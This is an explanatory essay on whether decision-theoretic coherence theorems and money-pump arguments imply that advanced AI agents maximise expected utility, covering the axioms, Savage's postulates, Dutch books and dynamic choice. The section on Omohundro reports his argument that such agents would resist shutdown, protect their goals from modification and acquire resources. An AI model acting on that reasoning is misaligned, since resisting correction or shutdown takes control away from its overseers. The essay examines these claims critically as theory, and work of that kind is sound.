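# Do coherence theorems constrain what advanced AI agents choose over time?

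## What is the argument that advanced AI agents must be coherent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its best-known results on choice under uncertainty go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage later extended them. According to these results, if an agent's preferences obey a short list of axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Writers on AI call these and related results coherence theorems. Here, an agent is coherent if its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

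Since 2007, a number of writers have argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems must be coherent, because an incoherent system would lose things it values. The argument is attractive because a result that held for every competent agent would let us predict something about systems that do not exist yet, whatever their design. Such a prediction has also become more relevant in practice. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that AI systems now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects, and that their safety depends on their goals and beliefs. However, coherence theorems concern a single ranking of options, while these systems act many times.

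### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, an agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when both are available. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) explicitly adopts this definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, not attribute mental states to them. A chess program can have preferences in this sense whether or not it has anything like a mind.

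Most options have uncertain outcomes. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Bales's example, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. When the outcomes are sums of money, one simple way to value a lottery is to average them, weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3.

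Expected utility is the same kind of average, with two changes. Utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, take the place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief take the place of known chances. For an act *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. Suppose a walker gives utility 1 to being dry with free hands, 0.7 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to being wet. Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Taking it has 0.7, so the walker takes it. Doubling all the utilities, or adding the same amount to each, would change none of the walker's choices, so the numbers mean nothing beyond the choices they fit.

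The words "as if" are important to this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, explains them with the example of a hospital administrator in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The administrator, Robert, has $100 million and cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and passes over a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such rearrangement is left, his decisions fit a single price per life. He has bought everything that costs less per life, except items too large for the remaining budget, and refused everything that costs more. Robert need not have thought of a price, and more than one price may fit his decisions. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and refuses every option above $600,000,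 with nothing on offer in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

### Dominated options, money pumps and policies

Robert's wasteful budget is an example of a dominated option, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A series of trades can also lead to a dominated outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she would have been better off not trading, however many apples an orange is worth to her.

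A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. In the standard case, the agent has cyclic preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the swap. The agent starts with C. A trader offers B in return for C and a cent, then A in return for B and a cent, then C in return for A and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with C again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits this agent, because it would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). An agent with any ranking without a cycle would have avoided this loss, and the money pump gives no reason to favour one such ranking over another.

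Each swap in the pump gives the agent something it prefers to what it hands over, including the cent, so no single swap is a mistake by its own preferences. The loss appears only over the whole series, which two more concepts help to analyze. A decision tree is a diagram that shows, in order, the points where the agent chooses and the points where chance decides, with the final outcomes at the ends of the branches. A policy (some writers say plan or strategy) specifies what the agent does at every choice point it may reach. In the pump, "accept every offer" and "refuse every offer" are both policies, and refusing dominates accepting.

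### The argument in premises

With these terms the coherence argument is short:

1. An agent that is not coherent is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will be coherent.

Bales, who sets out a version of the argument in order to criticise it, shows that each premise needs substantial support. Premise 1 needs a theorem that leads from the axioms to expected utility. It also needs a separate argument for each axiom, showing that someone could lead an agent that violates it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The premise uses the word "liable" because it concerns what the agent would do if it met the wrong offers, which may never happen. Premise 2 is a prediction that developers will put great effort into making their systems competent. A system open to sure losses is to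 that extent incompetent, so this effort should remove the weakness.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. A system could satisfy it without storing a utility function, as long as its choices fit one. Bales adds the premise that knowing a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps predict what it will do. The conclusion does not strictly require this premise, but anyone who wants to use the conclusion needs it.

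### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

In writing on AI, the argument begins with Steve Omohundro. Economists had presented expected utility as following from axioms that a rational person ought to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought this was a weak basis for claims about machines, since an AI that had evolved in some complicated way might not obey any particular list of axioms. He argued that it was much stronger to show that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. So he recast them as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

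In Omohundro's first example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley keeps driving around the Bay, using up time and fuel even with no trader involved. Omohundro considered two other kinds of vulnerability much more important. One arises when the odds are known, as in roulette, and the other when the agent has only partial information, as in a horse race. In both cases, a bookmaker can combine bets that the agent willingly accepts but that lose it money whatever happens. He claimed that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

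Omohundro also expected machines to become coherent, but his reason was self-improvement rather than the developers' effort that Bales appeals to. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours a day for a month. Evolution would remove this behaviour only if such bumpers were common, because natural selection works on situations that actually occur. Rivals in a market likewise exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, at least where the repair does not require too many resources, a condition he added in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. He therefore expected neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers all to converge on the same architecture. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial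 Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) describes this architecture as coming out of von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

Omohundro told an audience in 2007 that we can predict what a rational agent will do by finding the actions that raise its expected utility the most. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and an agent with more of them can usually do better at it. From this he derived four "drives": to use resources efficiently, to preserve oneself, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of increasing utility. His example was a chess program, which would resist being switched off because it could then win no more games, even though no programmer intended it to resist. If it planned far enough ahead, it would also try to get a spaceship, because most resources are in space. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes drives as tendencies that will be present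 unless something explicitly counteracts them. It argues that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent with altered goals would spend its future on something else, which is a bad outcome by its current goals. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that might gain by giving itself a visible taste for revenge to deter attackers.

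The step from coherence to power therefore needs a separate premise, that more resources help the agent achieve its goals. Omohundro stated this premise explicitly, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) repeated it as a claim about most goals. A coherent agent could in principle have a goal that extra resources do not help with. Coherence justifies treating a system of unknown design as one that chooses each act to best serve its goals.

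Yudkowsky's essay came ten years after Omohundro's first talk and relies much less on self-improvement. Its case rests on the number of results that support the same conclusion. Cyclic preferences over pizza toppings, inconsistent prices for fruit, and probabilities that do not sum to one can each lead an agent to give up something it wants and get nothing in return. In each case, adopting part of the expected-utility framework fixes the problem. Yudkowsky acknowledges that these demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and refers readers to the mathematical literature for the proofs, above all to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald.

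He is also more guarded than Omohundro about machines. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a powerful AI's circular choices are too subtle for people to notice, it will look coherent to them, and that may be enough for forecasting. His conclusion is an "interim answer" about how a sufficiently advanced machine might look to us, by default and approximately, if we could not catch it wasting anything. He draws no conclusion about power in the essay, and insists that coherence does not determine what an agent values. He refers the reader elsewhere for the strategies that capable agents tend to share.

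### Why time matters

Yudkowsky's last example adapts the Allais paradox, a pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million has a utility of 1, and $1 million has a utility of *x*, then the first preference requires *x* to be greater than 0.9. The second requires 0.45 to be greater than 0.5*x*, which makes *x* less than 0.9.

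The gambles can be arranged in a decision tree. A switch selects either A, $1 million for certain, or B, a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at A. Someone then tosses a fair coin. The agent gets nothing if the coin lands heads and the selected option if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent may pay one cent to move the switch to B. If it does and the coin lands tails, it may pay another cent to move the switch back to A. The agent therefore has three possible policies.

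| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | Nothing | $1 million |
| Move it to B and leave it there | Nothing, less 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, less 1 cent |
| Move it to B, then back to A | Nothing, less 1 cent | $1 million, less 2 cents |

An agent with the common preferences can rank these policies before the toss. It ranks moving the switch to B and leaving it there first, because it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million and the cent hardly matters. According to this ranking, the agent should leave the switch at B after tails. But the agent can also wait for tails and then rank its two remaining options. It then prefers paying another cent for a certain $1 million to keeping a 90% chance of $5 million. According to this second ranking, it should move the switch back.

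An agent that chooses without looking ahead pays both cents and ends up with the third policy in the table. Leaving the switch alone dominates that policy, because it saves one cent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. An agent that picks the best policy at the start and sticks to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, pays one cent and never pays to undo what it did. Its policy is not dominated, but no utility function fits its preferences any better than before.

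A coherent agent must rank the two options the same way before and after the toss. It prefers A if *x* is above 0.9 and B if *x* is below 0.9. Yudkowsky's equivalent practical advice is to ask whether the extra $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million, and to give the same answer in both situations.

The premises of the coherence argument are about strategies, meaning whole courses of action and what an agent loses by following them, while Omohundro's predictions are about single acts. Whether the premises support the predictions depends on what the constraint applies to. If it applies to each step, then an advanced agent's separate choices must all fit one utility function, and an observer can predict them one at a time, as Omohundro did. If it applies only to the policy, then a choice may look wrong by itself and still belong to a policy that wastes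 nothing, so an observer would have to know the policy to make sense of the choice. The constraint may also apply to neither, in which case an agent could avoid every dominated strategy without being coherent.

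## What do the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage prove?

Both results are representation theorems. Each starts from an agent's ranking of options and gives conditions under which a formula reproduces that ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as with bets on a fair coin. Savage's theorem also applies when no probabilities are given, as with an egg that may or may not be rotten. It derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

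### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the table below, X ≽ Y means the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ~ Y, means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stands for a mixture, a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
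|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | The ranking carries over from pair to pair | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every *p* above 0 and up to 1 |
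| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z, for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 |

The common preferences in the Allais paradox violate independence. Most people prefer the $1 million in the first pair of gambles but the chance of $5 million in the second, even though the second pair is just the first with each gamble mixed half and half with getting nothing. An agent violates continuity if it prefers two cents to one cent but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the extra cent.

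According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. It is easy to check that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so any two can be compared and the comparisons are transitive, which gives the first two axioms. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average *p* × EU(X) + (1 − *p*) × EU(Z). A shared component Z therefore adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison and cannot reverse it, which gives independence. Continuity holds because the average moves continuously from EU(Z) to EU(X) as *p* rises from 0 to 1.

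### From preferences to utilities

The other direction is more surprising, because the axioms mention no numbers except probabilities. The umbrella example shows where the utilities come from. The walker's best outcome is being dry with free hands, and the worst is being wet. The walker can either stay dry by carrying an umbrella or take a lottery between these two outcomes. If the lottery's chance of the best outcome is 1, the walker prefers the lottery, and if it is 0, the walker prefers the umbrella. Continuity rules out a sudden jump, so the walker is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 0.7, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

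Independence extends the method from single outcomes to lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives the walker a 0.5 chance of being dry with free hands, a 0.4 chance of being dry with the umbrella, and a 0.1 chance of being wet. Since the umbrella is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, independence lets us replace it with that chance without changing the lottery's value. The total chance of the best outcome is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, which equals the original lottery's expected utility, 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0. Any other lottery reduces in the same way to some chance of the best outcome, and independence also implies that the walker prefers a larger chance of it to a smaller one. This is why the formula is linear in the probabilities, with each outcome contributing its utility multiplied by its chance.

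The substitution also depends on the framework's assumption that a lottery whose prize is another lottery is the same option as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. This assumption leaves out the order in which chance events happen and any moment between them when the agent might choose again.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit these preferences. So do 1, 4 and 5, because Bangkok's utility is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The second set is four times the first plus one. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, the only other utility functions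 that represent them have the form *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* positive.

A ranking of outcomes, without preferences between lotteries, would leave much more freedom in assigning utilities. For example, one pair of outcomes could have utilities of 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. An even chance of each outcome in the first pair then has an expected utility of 3, against 2.5 for the second pair. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but makes the second expected utility 5, which reverses the comparison. Comparisons of expected utility are therefore meaningful only when preferences between lotteries have fixed the relative differences between the outcomes' utilities.

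### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage (1972) starts from three concepts in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

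| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage's first postulate requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. Savage recognized that some people might be unable to compare certain acts, and that this indecision might differ from indifference. His rough test for indifference was to add a tiny bonus to one act, which should make an indifferent person prefer it. He considered a theory that would allow incomparable acts but conjectured that it would be "a blind alley".

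The second postulate is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. The phrase "if he knew" introduces terms for knowledge that the theory does not define, so Savage's formal version mentions only acts. Suppose two acts, *f* and *g*, give the same consequence as each other in every state outside some event B. If the agent does not prefer *f* to *g*, it still does not prefer *f* to *g* when their consequences outside B are changed in any way that keeps the two acts the same as each other there.

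This lets Savage define a preference "given B". The agent prefers *f* to *g* given B if it prefers *f* to *g* once both acts have been altered to agree outside B. The agent has this preference now, about acts that differ only if B is true. The definition does not cover what the agent will prefer after it learns B.

Savage's third postulate is that learning of an event does not change preferences between consequences. He discusses an apparent counterexample in which a person buys a bathing suit for a picnic but would have preferred a tennis racket on learning that there was no water nearby. He answers that swimming with friends is a consequence in his sense, but owning a bathing suit is not. Consequences must therefore include everything the agent cares about. The fourth postulate is that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. The fifth is that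 the agent prefers some consequence to some other. The sixth is a form of continuity: if the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into events so small that changing either act in any one of them does not change the preference.

Savage derives probabilities from choices between bets. Suppose someone chooses one of two eggs and wins a dollar if that egg is good. If they choose the brown egg, they consider it more probable that the brown one is good. Such choices rank events by probability, and the sixth postulate turns the ranking into numbers. For example, suppose an agent considers the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. It would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain. Its probability of rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow the range,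 and Savage proves that only one set of probabilities fits all the agent's choices.

At this point every act has become a lottery. If the agent's probability that the egg is rotten is 0.1, breaking it into the bowl is a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet and a 0.1 chance of none. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes this step as converting a problem under uncertainty into one under risk, to which the analysis of lotteries then applies. The result is that the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g* exactly when

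Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are again unique up to scale and zero point. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the agent must also satisfy an additional axiom.

These numbers need not correspond to anything in the agent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that someone could satisfy Savage's axioms with preferences quite disconnected from their real beliefs and desires. A formula other than expected utility might describe their psychology better. This may not matter for forecasting behaviour, since both formulas would fit the same choices.

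### Preferences over every conceivable act

Savage's theorem requires an agent to have far more preferences than it will ever act on. The economist Isaiah Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that axioms like Savage's concern an agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison. The omelet example has six consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign a consequence to each state. The agent can carry out only three of them but must also rank the other 33, including an act that destroys the five good eggs if the sixth is good and makes a six-egg omelet if it is rotten.

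Savage's derivation also uses constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. For some consequences, such an act hardly makes sense. For example, no act wastes exactly one good egg when the egg is rotten. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) shows that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough as long as the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The agent must still have a complete ranking of a very large set of acts. A test of a real system can use only a finite number of its choices, and Andrews uses other theorems for that purpose.

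### One ranking at one time

Savage wrote that his theory "makes no formal reference to time". He considered the objection that one decision may lead to another. For example, if a rotten egg ruins the omelet, the cook must still decide what to have for breakfast. He answered by listing more acts at the start, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and so treating the chain of decisions as a single decision between policies.

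Taken to its limit, this would mean comparing every possible policy for the rest of one's life in full detail and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. His theory is nevertheless about the single choice of a policy. He thought that in practice people apply it to small, isolated problems, but he could give no general rule for selecting them.

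Savage also explained how the theory handles a choice made after an observation. Suppose an agent will learn whether B is true and then choose between *f* and *g*. The theory treats this as a single choice between four acts: *f* in either case, *g* in either case, *f* if B and *g* otherwise, or *g* if B and *f* otherwise. If the agent prefers *g* to *f* given B, the best of the four acts gives *g* when B is true. So the sure-thing principle connects the parts of a policy. However, the agent ranks all four acts before it learns anything, and the postulates do not guarantee that it will still prefer *g* to *f* once it knows that B is true.

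Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also constrain only the preferences an agent holds at a single time. Independence connects an agent's present ranking of two lotteries with its present ranking of the mixtures formed by combining each with the same third lottery, but it does not connect the agent's ranking before a coin toss with its ranking afterward.

The theorems do not constrain how an agent's preferences on one day relate to its preferences on another, so they do not rule out losses caused by changing preferences. For example, an agent that has coffee on Monday prefers tea and pays one cent to swap. On Tuesday it prefers coffee and pays one cent to swap back. Its preferences on each day may satisfy all four axioms, with a different utility function each day, but it ends up with the coffee it started with and two cents less.

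### Does an incoherent agent lose anything?

The coherence argument needs the premise that an incoherent agent is liable to choose dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for this premise and concluded that none of them supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem give conditions under which an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula. Neither covers what happens to an agent whose preferences do not fit. Nor do two other results on his list, the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which is also a representation theorem, and Cox's theorem, which is about degrees of belief.

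Thornley also rejects Omohundro's claim to have derived expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. An agent without cyclic preferences may still leave some options unranked, which violates completeness. Omohundro also left out the continuity axiom. For choices with known odds, he presented his argument as a simpler variant of one that Green published in 1987, but Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of that one.

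Two of the results that Thornley discusses do concern losses. The first is Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies. It is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The second is Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

In Andrews's statement of the theorem, an agent gives a probability *p*(E) to each of a finite number of events. For each event, a bettor chooses a positive or negative stake *b*. The bettor receives *b* × (1 − *p*(E)) if the event happens and −*b* × *p*(E) if not, and the agent takes the other side. According to the theorem, some set of stakes gives the agent a sure loss if and only if its numbers cannot be extended to a consistent set of probabilities.

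Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to Ash winning a horse race and 0.3 to Birch winning, but only 0.7 to either winning. Since they cannot both win, the last probability should be 0.8. At these odds the agent will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if Ash wins, and 30p for one worth £1 if Birch wins. It will also sell, for 70p, a ticket worth £1 if either wins.

| Winner | Ticket on Ash | Ticket on Birch | Ticket sold on either | Agent's total |
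|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | +50p | −30p | −30p | −10p |
| Birch | −50p | +70p | −30p | −10p |
| Another horse | −50p | −30p | +70p | −10p |

The agent loses 10p whichever horse wins. If it had given the third event a probability of 0.8, it would have sold the last ticket for 80p and broken even. The theorem proves that an agent that will take either side of any bet at its stated odds can be made to lose for certain if and only if those odds break the rules of probability. The agent makes all three bets before the race, so no later choice is involved.

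The theorem covers only beliefs. An agent can have consistent probabilities and still combine them with its goals in a way that no utility function fits. For example, people with the common Allais preferences may agree completely on what a 45% or a 90% chance is. Thornley makes the same point about a related argument that does involve time. The standard rule for updating probabilities, called conditionalization, is to discard the states that the evidence rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. An agent that updates by any other rule can end up accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This argument constrains how the agent's beliefs change, but not its preferences.

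### The dispute over the term

Many comments on Thornley's essay objected to its title. One reader loosely defined a coherence theorem as any proof that an agent which follows certain principles must have a certain property, a definition that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly meets. The objections also included a comparison with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining ranked votes can meet a short list of conditions together. Some voting systems fall outside its scope, but nobody concludes from this that there are no impossibility theorems about voting.

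This part of the dispute is about wording, and the objectors have a reasonable case, since "coherence theorem" is a natural name for a result that derives expected utility from principles of consistent choice. Thornley accepts that the theorems qualify under the looser definition, but replies that the premise about dominated strategies remains unproven whatever we call them. He is right. The looser definition fits the theorems only because it drops the claim about losses, which the coherence argument depends on.

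Thornley disputes the claim that every incoherent agent would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He argues that an agent could be incoherent and still avoid dominated strategies in every situation, and his example is an agent with incomplete preferences. The claim covers possible situations that never arise, so it also applies to a powerful system that is incoherent only in some trivial matter that never comes up. Some readers had such systems in mind when they thought Thornley was attacking an extreme position.

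*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), an essay written in response, grants that the term may have been unfortunate and tries to settle the claim itself. It states the claim as a precise conjecture that in a game with any number of turns, every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated. It then gives a counterexample. A player may refuse to play and get 0, or name a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the player gets −1, and otherwise 1. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But refusing never maximises expected utility, because with infinitely many numbers to choose from, there is always one whose probability of being the hidden number is below 1/2, and naming it has positive expected utility. The same is true if losing is a thousand times as bad as winning is good, because there is also always a number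 whose probability is below 1 in 1,001.

The counterexample refutes the conjecture in its general form, but it depends on an infinite supply of numbers, and the essay leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter objected that a player who refuses every favourable bet merely because the bet might lose is doing something wrong, even if no other strategy dominates refusal.

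Supporters of the premise can still appeal to money-pump arguments. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published such arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022. Unlike the theorems, these arguments need assumptions about how an agent chooses at later points in a decision tree. Thornley disputes the assumption that an agent's choice at a later point does not depend on what it turned down earlier.

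## Which assumptions about time lead to expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single time, so we need further assumptions to constrain a series of choices. Three assumptions about time together imply independence, the axiom that the common Allais preferences violate.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the policy it judged best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a familiar failure, in which someone plans to save for retirement but prefers to spend the money whenever they could save it.

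Separability means that a choice depends only on what is still possible. If an agent satisfies it, its choice between tea and coffee doesn't depend on what it has already turned down, or on what it would have won if an earlier coin toss had gone the other way. The agent that swaps coffee for tea on Monday and swaps back on Tuesday satisfies separability, because each day it takes the drink it then prefers. It violates dynamic consistency if it planned on Monday to keep the tea.

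The remaining assumption is that only final outcomes and their probabilities matter. Two policies that lead to the same lottery are then equally good, even if one requires an early choice and the other a late one.

The names of these assumptions vary. Many economists call separability "consequentialism". The economist Peter Hammond, whose derivation follows, calls it "consistency" and uses "consequentialism" for a requirement that combines the other two.

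### Hammond's derivation of independence

According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, economists first studied inconsistent choice over time in cases without risk, where an agent's tastes change. Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) extended the analysis to risk and derived the independence axiom from it.

Suppose an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y. It faces a decision tree that begins with a chance event. With probability *p* the agent then chooses between X and Y, and otherwise it receives Z. It therefore has two policies, "take X" and "take Y".

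1. If the agent reaches the choice, only X and Y are still possible. By separability it chooses as it would if someone had simply offered it X or Y, so it takes X, whatever Z is.
2. By dynamic consistency, what it does at that point matches the policy it judged best at the start. So at the start it prefers "take X" to "take Y".
3. "Take X" leads to the mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z, and "take Y" leads to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z. Since only outcomes and probabilities matter, the agent prefers the first mixture to the second, with or without a tree.

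This is the independence axiom. Step 2 requires an exact match between plans and later choices. If the agent had been indifferent between the two policies at the start, "take Y" would have been acceptable then but not later. The definition of consistent planning in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) rules this out. It requires the plans an agent finds acceptable at a later point to be exactly what remains of the plans it found acceptable at the start.

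Hammond's own version starts with behaviour and derives preferences from it. *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* restates the method. We work backwards through a tree to find every lottery the agent could reach. At a choice point, it can reach any lottery that one of the branches offers. At a chance point, it can reach any mixture that combines one lottery from each branch, weighted by the branch's probability. The lotteries that the agent's behaviour leads to must then depend only on the set of lotteries it could have reached, not on the shape of the tree.

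The same method rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pick A if it could choose among all three. Now suppose it can either take B or go on to a choice between A and C. It can still reach all three options, so it should end up with A, but when it then chooses between A and C, it takes C. If it would pick B or C from the full set, a similar tree produces the same conflict.

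Completeness is easier to derive. Hammond assumes that the agent finds at least one option acceptable at every choice point, and counts the agent as indifferent between two options if it finds both acceptable. But an agent that could not compare the two options might behave the same way in that one choice.

These assumptions do not imply continuity. Hammond's example is an agent that minimises the chance of the worst of three outcomes and considers the chance of the best one only to break ties. This agent satisfies all the assumptions about time, but no single utility function represents its preferences. Hammond therefore has to assume continuity separately to derive expected utility.

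### The Allais preferences in a tree

Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox used a coin toss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses the original numbers, which fit into two decision trees that differ in only one prize. In both trees, the agent has a 0.11 chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise it receives a fixed prize, which is $1 million in one tree and nothing in the other.

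| Policy | Fixed prize of $1 million | Fixed prize of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | $1 million for certain | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Take the gamble | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer the certain $1 million in the first column but the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. An agent with these preferences starts with a policy of taking the million in the tree with a fixed prize and gambling in the tree without one. Once it reaches the choice, the fixed prize is no longer available and both trees offer the same two options, so separability requires the same choice in both. Whichever option the agent chooses, it breaks its policy in one of the trees.

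A coherent agent has no such conflict. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $5 million and *x* for $1 million, as before, it prefers to take the million in both trees if *x* is above 10/11 and to gamble in both if *x* is below. The same threshold applies when it reaches the choice.

An agent can break its policy without getting a dominated result. Suppose it planned to gamble in the tree with no fixed prize but then took the million. Viewed from the start, this gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. It ranked that below the planned gamble, but no available policy dominates it.

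### Conditional preference and updating

Savage's theory raises the same problem for events without known probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, which Gustafsson also discusses, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But they also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay on yellow, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

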